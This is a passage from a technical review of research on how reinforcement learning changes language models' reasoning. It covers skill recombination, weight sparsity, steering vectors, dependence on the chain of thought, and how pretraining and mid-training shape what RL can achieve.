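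Sun and colleagues think the model discovered the key strategy at that point. But steady improvement could produce a similar curve. Under the idealised update, going from 0.01% to 1% would take as long as going from 1% to 50%, but only the second increase would be noticeable on a graph. Correct programs would also be rare at first. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, so a success rate of 0.01% would produce about one correct program every 13 steps.

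Partial credit was not enough on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on other puzzles helped only when they were closely related to the target puzzles. Practising another kind of pattern matching prepared the model for the colour-pattern puzzles, but practising puzzles that treated colours as binary digits did not, even though the two kinds of practice puzzle were about equally hard.

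In another experiment, the same researchers trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It practised six skills separately, such as handling gravity or a rotating container. Afterwards it solved 60 to 70% of the problems in several new combinations of these skills, compared with almost none before. The model did not need to practise combinations, perhaps because a program can contain the code for each skill side by side. In contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately usually did not enable models to solve problems that required both. The bouncing-ball model still solved almost no problems with qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as paths that repeat perfectly because of special starting conditions.

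### Beyond artificial tasks

Artificial tasks make it much easier to control what a model has seen, but real problems rarely divide into such clear steps. *Composition-RL* (2026) comes closer to ordinary training by joining existing problems, so that the model needs the answer to one to solve the next. After reinforcement learning on pairs, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. A model with 30 billion weights scored 78%, compared with 58%. These models may have learned to solve such chains in pretraining, so the experiment shows that practising combinations is useful but not that the resulting skill is new.

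Kong and colleagues looked for recombination of skills in the reasoning of two released versions of Qwen3-4B on 643 mathematics problems. They labelled each step by the skill it used, such as setting up an equation or splitting a problem into cases. The version with more reinforcement learning used more varied short sequences of these skills. This result is only suggestive, because the two versions may differ in other parts of their training.

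### Is a combination a new ability?

The model gained something useful by combining two known operations, since the combined steps let it solve problems that it had failed thousands of times. In a strict sense, the step from *bae* to *a* adds nothing, because it follows from two rules that the model already knew. But most of mathematics also follows from a few basic rules, and we still say that someone who learns a useful lemma has learned something.

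There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model a method when the model hasn't already learned its parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen model and arithmetic puzzles. Some puzzles gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version of the model had learned only to work forwards. It solved 10.7% of the reverse puzzles before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after. It did not learn to start from the result and undo the operations one at a time.

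Another model had learned to work in both directions but chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it which direction suited which puzzle, and its overall accuracy rose from 47% to 96%. It also got better at working in those directions, provided that the puzzles used in reinforcement learning were longer than those it had already learned from.

The forward-only model might have needed more training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, whereas macro contractions became common in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment only after several thousand. The steps are not directly comparable, but a short run can easily end before a slow-developing procedure appears.

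## What changes inside the model during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning could improve a model's answers by building new mechanisms or by training the model to use existing ones at better times. The answers alone make it hard to tell which has happened, so researchers have compared weights, activations and written reasoning before and after training. Many of their studies use distilled models, which learned to imitate another model's solutions and may have had no reinforcement learning, so the findings may not apply to models trained with it.

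### How many weights change?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% stayed the same even after thousands of training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% of weights unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread across the layers, and nearly every weight matrix changed to a similar extent.

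To find out whether the other weights mattered, the researchers repeated two training runs and froze every weight that had not changed the first time. One run used PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also scores intermediate steps, and the other used DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The partly frozen models did at least as well as the originals. On MATH500, for example, the PRIME model scored 72.2%, compared with 69.8% after full training. More than 90% of the final weights also matched those from full training, though much of this agreement is automatic because the frozen weights had barely moved in the full run.

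Reinforcement learning may not depend on changing particular weights. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a random subset of weights can match full reinforcement learning, although smaller subsets need higher learning rates.

Mukherjee and colleagues trace the small number of changes mainly to the training data. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains on the model's own correct answers, left 91% of one model's weights unchanged. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning seems to change few weights because, like rejection fine-tuning, it trains on text that the model already finds likely.

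### Learning or rounding?

Models usually run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a change $\Delta w$ to a weight $w$ is visible in this format only if

$$|\Delta w| \gtrsim \frac{|w|}{256}$$

A weight of 0.02 would have to change by about 0.00008 for its rounded value to change. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one update changes the weight by about 0.000003. The training software keeps a more precise copy in which these small changes add up, but it would take about 26 updates in the same direction to change the rounded value.

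Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% looked unchanged after rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same for a 30-billion-weight model under five kinds of reinforcement learning.

These figures describe single steps, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after whole training runs. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the whole-run comparison with a tolerance proportional to each weight's size, because a fixed tolerance can overlook large relative changes in small weights. Under this stricter test, reinforcement learning still left far more weights unchanged (36 to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6 to 18.8%). But when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights changed. Reinforcement learning seems to adjust most of a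 model's weights, many of them by too little for these comparisons to detect.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because separate runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five models trained from the same distilled model on different data. In a typical weight matrix, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. They attribute this to the structure of the pretrained network, which steers updates away from the directions in which its weight matrices act most strongly. Rounding may also contribute to the overlap, since small weights need smaller changes to register and all five runs started with the same small weights.

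*Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds less agreement between runs when it compares the directions of their updates. Supervised runs converged on shared directions, but separate reinforcement learning runs did not. Two reinforcement learning runs can evidently change the same weights in different ways.

The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, because small changes to many weights can greatly alter its behaviour. Researchers have to examine the model's computations to find out what the changes do.

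### Steering a base model

If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations such as checking a result, its base model should be able to perform them when something triggers them at the right moment. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used each reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its solutions into 5 to 15 categories, then trained a steering vector for each category. A steering vector is a direction added to the base model's activations to induce that kind of step.

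In the combined system, the base model writes the solution. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine a category, and the software adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{steered base} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

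The models trained purely by reinforcement learning came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family. On MATH500, the results included:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
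| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the distilled ones. For the first group, the software steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens. In control experiments on two of these pairs, choosing the category at random reduced the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Steering with random vectors of the same size made the base model perform worse than no steering.

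This is strong evidence that the base models could already perform many of the operations that reinforcement learning made more useful. It agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that replacing about 4% of a base model's tokens gave it most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. Steering passes on less information than a replacement token, because the software chooses among at most 15 directions. But the reasoning model still processes the whole solution as it develops, so the combined system also benefits from how the reasoning model selects the next step.

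The unexplained part is larger than average in the bigger models. On MATH500, steering left 40 to 50% of the gap unclosed for the 7- and 32-billion-weight models, which had also gained the most from reinforcement learning. The method may be too coarse, since a single vector for checking can't specify which check to make. Or the reasoning models may perform the operations more reliably than their base models, or have learned some that the base models lack. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could come from limits in how they trained the vectors, and the same could be true here.

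Learning when to use an operation can also be a substantial ability in itself. To check a result at the right time, a model has to detect that the result might be wrong. And learning when to use existing operations can't explain the merged steps in Abdulsalam and colleagues' string language, because those steps never appeared in the pretraining text.

### A signal that the base model doesn't act on

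Backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another, may already exist in the base model. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for its origin in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This model was trained by distillation, so the study doesn't test reinforcement learning directly.

The researchers fed the distilled model's solutions into its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They subtracted the average activations to get a direction associated with backtracking. When they added this direction to the distilled model's activations, the model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The direction was about as effective as one taken from the distilled model, and it did not work simply by making those words more likely. Adding either direction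 to the base model produced no backtracking.

The base model represented something relevant without using it to backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that training connected this existing representation to a new behaviour, which is more than learning when to use a procedure the model already had, but less than learning one from scratch. The direction is only part of the mechanism, since it was often active when the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it.

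This is compatible with the low recovery that Venhoff and colleagues found for distilled models. A base model may contain the information a behaviour needs but lack the circuit that acts on it, so adding a vector to its activations won't be enough to produce the behaviour.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studies a model with a separate thinking mode. Reinforcement learning moved the model's activations towards that mode even though the reward depended only on the final answer. The paper suggests that GRPO's advantages may favour responses that already resemble thinking, much as they favoured long solutions in Tsilivis and colleagues' parity task.

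### New attention heads

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which read information from earlier positions independently of one another. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, estimated which heads contribute most to a model's output before and after training, and called a head emergent if it was in this group only after training. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B added many emergent heads, most of which remained until the end of training. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added fewer, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated.

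An emergent head isn't necessarily new, because it may have been just below the cutoff before training. The researchers also used the opening words of each model's own answers to find its circuit, so some of the difference between circuits may come from the text rather than the models' internal workings.

Ablations give mixed evidence that the heads matter. Removing 5 to 10 emergent heads from a distilled 1.5-billion-weight model lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-weight version, the same kind of ablation raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing about ten heads from the model after supervised fine-tuning brought many scores close to zero. But a collapse doesn't show that a head is specialised for reasoning, because removing heads involved in trivia questions from the smaller distilled model brought all its scores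 to zero.

For GRPO, Park and colleagues instead changed the strength of the corresponding heads in the original model. Halving the strength of a group that had emerged early in training cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 3.3%, but raised it on MATH from 56% to 63%. These heads clearly influence the answers, but the experiment doesn't show that they produced GRPO's improvement, because Park and colleagues did not remove them from the improved model. The number of heads GRPO activates also depends on the starting model. In Llama 3.2 1B, it activated many more heads in later training, spread over the early and middle layers.

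### The most uncertain tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked which parts of an answer reinforcement learning needs to train on. They measured a model's uncertainty at position $t$ by the entropy of its next-token probabilities $p_t$:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Entropy measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.056 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%. In solutions by Qwen3-8B, more than half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", which can change the direction of an argument, while the most certain tended to complete a word or formula.

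The researchers then trained three base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using either every token or only the most uncertain 20%. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Base model | All tokens | Most uncertain 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. Wang and colleagues also found that mostly the same positions were uncertain before and after training. Of the positions in the top fifth for uncertainty in the trained 14-billion-weight model, 87% were also in the top fifth for its base model. Training on the uncertain tokens also worked better for Llama 3.1 8B, but they consider that result less convincing because accuracy was low with either method.

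These results support the view that reinforcement learning mainly changes a model's choices between possible next steps. Part of the pattern follows from the policy gradient, however. Before the model turns its scores for the possible tokens into probabilities, the gradient for the score of a sampled token with probability $p$ and advantage $A$ is

$$A(1-p)$$

This is $0.5A$ for a token at 50% but $0.01A$ for one at 99%. Leaving out the most certain tokens therefore removes little of the training signal.

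Leaving a token out of the update also doesn't keep the model's computation at that position fixed, because feedback from later tokens still reaches it. The model could learn to do a calculation better there so that it makes a better choice several words later. The experiment shows where the useful feedback comes from, but training may still improve how the model carries out its steps.

### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

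A model could learn to write better reasoning without relying on it more. Researchers test how much a model relies on its chain of thought by removing or altering it and asking for the answer immediately. Lanham and colleagues used such tests in 2023, before reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards became common, and found that larger gains in accuracy did not necessarily mean that the model relied on the reasoning more.

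Some tasks practically require a model to use its chain of thought. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on what any transformer can do when its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it. The limit comes from the fixed depth of a forward pass, so it holds however the model was trained. They tested it on a task that amounts to combining a sequence of rotations, with 60 possible results. Small four-layer transformers solved sequences of up to 128 rotations when they wrote out each intermediate result, but their accuracy fell to about 1.7%, the same as guessing, when filler replaced those results.

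Models trained with reinforcement learning on the final answer still depended on their written steps. On sequences of 32 rotations, they scored 71 to 80% with those steps and, again, about as well as guessing without them. This limit applies only when the sequence is long enough relative to the model's depth. An eight-layer model trained to answer without written steps still got 89% of 64-rotation sequences right.

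He and colleagues also tested three distilled models and Qwen3-32B on mathematics problems. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, and by 82 points for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as deleting the reasoning did.

Shuffling the sentences did no harm, which suggests that the model mostly looks for the one that states the answer. The tests are therefore less informative about earlier steps, which may have been essential for reaching the answer even if they are unnecessary once it is written. Cutting the reasoning short supports a similar conclusion. With the first half of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the AIME 2024 problems, and that half already contained the answer in 38% of cases.

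The same pattern appeared in 19 checkpoints of Qwen3 models trained with GRPO, whether they were rewarded for correct answers or at random. Reinforcement learning thus preserved the models' dependence on their reasoning.

On easier tasks it can reduce that dependence. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measures the effect of reasoning by cutting it off after each of its $T$ tokens. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's eventual answer after the first $k$ tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

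$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The score is therefore near zero if the model would give the same answer before it starts reasoning, and high if the answer becomes likely only at the end.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks with verifiable answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Causal importance can fall even when the reasoning is still useful, because a model that finds the answer halfway and then checks it scores lower than one that stops as soon as it finds it. But a score near zero means the answer was settled almost from the start.

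A comparison with models trained to answer without reasoning supports this reading. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, these models did at least as well as those trained with reasoning. On the other tasks, the models trained with reasoning did better by 18 percentage points on average.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports a similar result for unwritten reasoning, applying the same interventions to a chess model before and after reinforcement learning. The model has four positions where it can compute without writing anything. Training raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 58%, but replacing the contents of those positions changed neither figure, so the improvement did not come from the model relying more on their contents.

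Demonstrations can make a model rely more on its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards* first fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations by o3-mini, for eight tasks where written reasoning had had almost no effect. After reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the demonstrations, and accuracy was also higher. Adding causal importance to the reward also increased this reliance without lowering accuracy, but it did not reliably help on tasks that the model could almost never solve at first.

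## What must pretraining supply before reinforcement learning works?

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already produces at least occasionally, so its results depend on pretraining. To study this dependence, several groups have pretrained small models on different amounts or types of text, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each.

### Three stages of training on chess

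Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict the next token in games people played on the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a marker for special events such as check. The games contain no commentary, so the models saw moves but no written reasoning.

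Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to reason by writing out moves. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained model generated several possible continuations, and software arranged them as a tree search. The training text ended with the continuation that a chess engine rated best. In the last stage, the models were trained on puzzles with GRPO. They wrote out a search, then their moves, and received a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution.

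The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, in four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million weights. For puzzles of intermediate difficulty, one formula describes the share solved at the first attempt:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\left(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss on new games, $N$ the number of weights, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ the compute spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations.

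The first term, $f(L)$, is the success rate after reinforcement learning with the reference amount of compute. It rises exponentially as the loss falls. With the fitted values, the predicted success rate is 14% at a loss of 0.55 and 24% at a loss of 0.50.

The function $g(N,T)$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. It grows with the logarithms of both $T$ and $N$, but more strongly with $T$. A model pretrained on ten times as many tokens gains nearly 2 percentage points more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. More pretraining therefore leads to better results at a given amount of reinforcement learning and to faster improvement as that amount increases.

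The rank correlation between pretraining loss and performance after reinforcement learning had an absolute value of 0.93 at the smallest amount of compute considered and 0.99 at the reference amount. Loss predicted performance before reinforcement learning less well, so a model's score after fine-tuning can fail to reflect some of what it gained in pretraining.

The formula's predictions for runs left out of the fit were off by about 2 percentage points. When Shen and colleagues left out every run of the largest model, the error for those runs rose to almost 5 points, so predictions for much larger models are uncertain. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because it puts no ceiling on the success rate. The strongest models' success rates were already levelling off on easy puzzles.

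### How much compute should go to each stage?

The formula also predicts the best split of a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning should get about 20% at the budget where a model with 50 million weights becomes the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where one with 680 million does. Predicted performance changes little near the best split, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. At small budgets, starting reinforcement learning sooner doesn't make up for a weaker pretrained model.

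This advice applies when the model gets one attempt per puzzle (pass@1). With 16 attempts, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

To see whether the pattern extends beyond chess, the researchers pretrained a language model with 1 billion weights, mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Lower pretraining loss again predicted better final performance, and checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster. But all the checkpoints came from a single run, in which loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the test can't separate the effects of loss and token count. It also can't show how model size matters, since it used only one model.

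### What happens to individual moves

A chess position has few legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could track the probability of each one. They first tested whether reinforcement learning merely sharpens the fine-tuned model, as Karan and Du's sampler sharpens a base model. If it does, raising every move's probability to the same power should reproduce the effect. In a model with 50 million weights, the best power accounted for only 17% of the change from reinforcement learning.

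Training changed the model's move probabilities in three ways. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's top three, and training made it more likely. On hard puzzles, training sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. It also sometimes made the wrong move the model already favoured more likely, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

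Some invented numbers for a puzzle with a single move show why this raises pass@1 more than pass@16:

| Change | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct favourite strengthened | 60% → 90% | Over 99.9% both times |
| Rare correct move raised | 3% → 30% | 39% → 99.7% |
| Wrong favourite strengthened | 3% → 0.5% | 39% → 8% |

If the model's favourite move is already correct, making it more likely doesn't raise pass@16, because the model would have found the move within 16 attempts anyway. On hard puzzles, gains from strengthening rare correct moves can be cancelled out by losses from strengthening wrong favourites. Pass@16 can therefore stay the same even when there are large changes in which puzzles the model solves.

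The model already gave the rare moves some probability before reinforcement learning. GRPO sampled eight attempts per puzzle, so a move with a probability of 3% appears in about a fifth of such groups. Raising that probability still amplifies an occasional success, even though the model's most common answer changes completely. Reinforcement learning also broadened the written searches without making them deeper, and the models still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

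### Problems just out of reach

Chess puzzles vary in difficulty, but nobody can say exactly which skills each one requires. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) uses generated arithmetic word problems whose difficulty is set by the number of operations. A model with 100 million weights learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. It could then solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but hardly any with 15 to 20, even in 128 attempts. A solution counted only if every step and the answer were correct.

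Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on problems from different ranges of difficulty. On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both in that range and on the hardest problems, by up to 42%. Training on easier problems, or on ones with 17 to 20 operations, did little to raise the reward. They call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", and recommend choosing problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves in one of many attempts.

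We would expect this from GRPO, because its advantages vanish when all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail. In the experiment, practice at the edge of the model's ability also helped with problems well beyond it.

The required pretraining could be simple. In another experiment, the model learned to solve long problems about animals in zoos, but the only school problems in its pretraining text had two operations. When these school problems made up 0.1% of the text or less, reinforcement learning on both topics did not produce good results on longer school problems. At 1%, it succeeded even on those with 20 operations. But 1% of this corpus is still 100 million tokens, and the threshold may differ in a corpus of ordinary text.

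When about a fifth of the pretraining problems came from the hardest part of the 2 to 10 range, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on the longest problems by more than 22 points. A larger share of these problems improved the final model further, but reinforcement learning added less because the pretrained model could already do more.

### What mid-training adds

Mid-training can prepare a model by introducing problems close to those it will practise on in reinforcement learning. To compare the two stages fairly, Zhang and colleagues converted reinforcement learning into the number of mid-training tokens that would cost the same:

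$$T_{\text{RL}} = \tfrac{5}{3}\,N r \ell$$

Here, $N$ is the number of problems the model practises on, $r$ the number of attempts at each and $\ell$ the number of tokens per attempt. The factor is 5/3 because prediction takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, while GRPO takes 10. The extra 4 come from generating the attempts and running the reference model. At this rate, 100 steps of reinforcement learning take as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

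With equal compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest unfamiliar problems than reinforcement learning alone. Pass@1 was highest when 80% of the compute went to mid-training for problems with 11 to 14 operations, and when 80% went to reinforcement learning for the hardest problems.

The advantage of mid-training partly disappeared at larger compute budgets. At the equivalent of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training used worked solutions, while reinforcement learning received only a score for each attempt, so some of the benefit of mid-training at small budgets may come from the extra information in the solutions.

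Reinforcement learning usually works better on Qwen models than on Llama models. In a more realistic test, *OctoThinker* (2025) tried to close this gap by mid-training Llama in two stages. The first stage used a steady learning rate and improved the model's mathematics. In the second, the learning rate fell while separate copies were trained on different data, which gave them different styles of reasoning. *OctoThinker* reports that these Llama models matched stronger Qwen models after reinforcement learning. This suggests that much of the difference between the two families comes from their training data.

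### When mastering the steps is not enough

*Primitives and Paths* proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning begins: whether a model ever completes a solution, and whether it can do each step alone. One measure, full-solution support, is pass@k at the largest number of attempts one can afford. The other, primitive coverage, is the success rate on the solution's weakest step:

$$c = \min_j q_j$$

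Here $q_j$ is how often the model performs step $j$ correctly when the prompt supplies the intermediate result and names the operation. If a model gets two steps right 99% of the time and a third step right 40% of the time, its coverage is 40%.

If a model knows the individual steps and often completes full solutions, reinforcement learning should make those solutions more reliable. If it knows the steps but almost never completes a solution, learning depends on whether any attempts earn a reward. If it also lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

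An experiment with five-digit strings tested this. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, starting again from 0 after 9. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both kinds. The table gives pass@1 before and after the same reinforcement learning:

| Earlier supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
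|---|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 mixed problems | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Only moving the digit, plus 300 mixed problems | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

In the first row, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. The two Qwen models learned nothing from reinforcement learning, so mastering the individual operations was not enough for them. A hundred worked examples of combining the operations were enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

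Gemma seems to contradict this, but its training records show that before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes may have been enough to start the process. However, this explanation came only after the result, which the measurement on test problems had failed to predict.

The last row raises doubts about the second measure. These models could almost never add 3 when asked to do only that, yet they did it within some longer solutions and improved with reinforcement learning. Testing a step in isolation can therefore miss a skill that the model can use within a longer solution. The paper acknowledges that it has not established whether primitive coverage predicts anything that full-solution support does not.

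### What kind of solution does the loop amplify?

Pretraining also affects which problem-solving method the model eventually adopts. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights on mathematical text mixed with three sets of worked solutions. Two sets contained solutions in computer code, each in a different style, and the third contained solutions in ordinary language. They could recognise each style in a model's answers and track it through reinforcement learning on grade-school problems.

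The models quickly came to use one style almost exclusively. Most of the improvement in pass@1 came during this change, while pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. A stronger KL penalty preserved some variety with little loss in pass@1.

During reinforcement learning, models usually settled on the style that was most accurate at the start. One small model began with 62% of its answers in one code style and 28% in a more accurate one, then switched to the more accurate style. When the researchers doubled the amount of the less accurate style in pretraining, a new model began with similar proportions but settled on that style, and its overall accuracy fell. The larger models tended to settle on ordinary language, which in one case was the rarest style at the start and less accurate than one of the code styles.

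Neither a style's starting frequency nor its starting accuracy fully predicts whether it will become dominant, possibly because the model improves faster in some styles than in others. The models also became more accurate within their dominant style, and reinforcement learning on grade-school problems raised accuracy on harder ones. On MATH-500, a model trained on ordinary-language solutions to competition-style problems rose from 33.4% to 43.6%, and one trained only on code solutions to grade-school problems rose from 4.8% to 9.6%.

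General habits of reasoning can matter too. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) identified four: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Models that lacked these habits improved less with the same reinforcement learning, but made large gains after a small amount of fine-tuning on examples of them. Continued pretraining on text rich in these habits also enabled a model that had stopped improving to keep getting better.

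Gandhi and colleagues added the habits deliberately, so their experiment is better evidence than a comparison between existing models. The useful habits probably depend on the task, and they leave open which ones would help with programming, games or creative writing.

### How early can reinforcement learning begin?

Reinforcement learning may need little pretraining before it works. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and applied GRPO directly to intermediate checkpoints. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did as well as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning,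 although the model had never trained on the worked solutions used for fine-tuning.

With 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed to improve when the researchers changed only the random seed, and the 18% comes from runs that worked. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning was less effective than supervised fine-tuning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining fixed this. Increasing the model to 4 billion weights improved its starting accuracy but not its gain from reinforcement learning.

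This is compatible with the chess study, in which starting reinforcement learning early gave poor results. Shen and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute, whereas Bansal and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving. Reinforcement learning can help an early checkpoint a lot even when using the same compute for more pretraining would help more.

Starting reinforcement learning early also left scores on general benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points. However, fine-tuning on about 23 different solutions to each problem gave higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning did. Varied text can supply alternatives that a model might not find by sampling its own answers. Averaging the weight updates from the two methods at every step gave higher pass@32 than any other method that used one solution per problem, but pass@1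 was lower.

### Which disagreements remain?

Much of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities comes from testing models in different states. Yue and colleagues used problems that base models could often solve given enough attempts, while Yuan and colleagues used unfamiliar combinations of known functions. Zhang and colleagues found both patterns in a single model, depending on the number of operations.

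Findings on the role of supervised fine-tuning are harder to reconcile. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when it started from a pretrained checkpoint and slightly lowered it when it started from a fine-tuned one. They conclude that the narrowing reported elsewhere results largely from fine-tuning. But Yue and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both found narrowing in models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

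The success of reinforcement learning may depend on whether the model has already seen many solutions to similar problems, at any stage of training. Zhao and colleagues put such solutions directly into pretraining. The number of attempts could also explain part of the conflict, because some base models catch up only after more than 32 attempts. Testing the early checkpoints with hundreds of attempts would help settle this.

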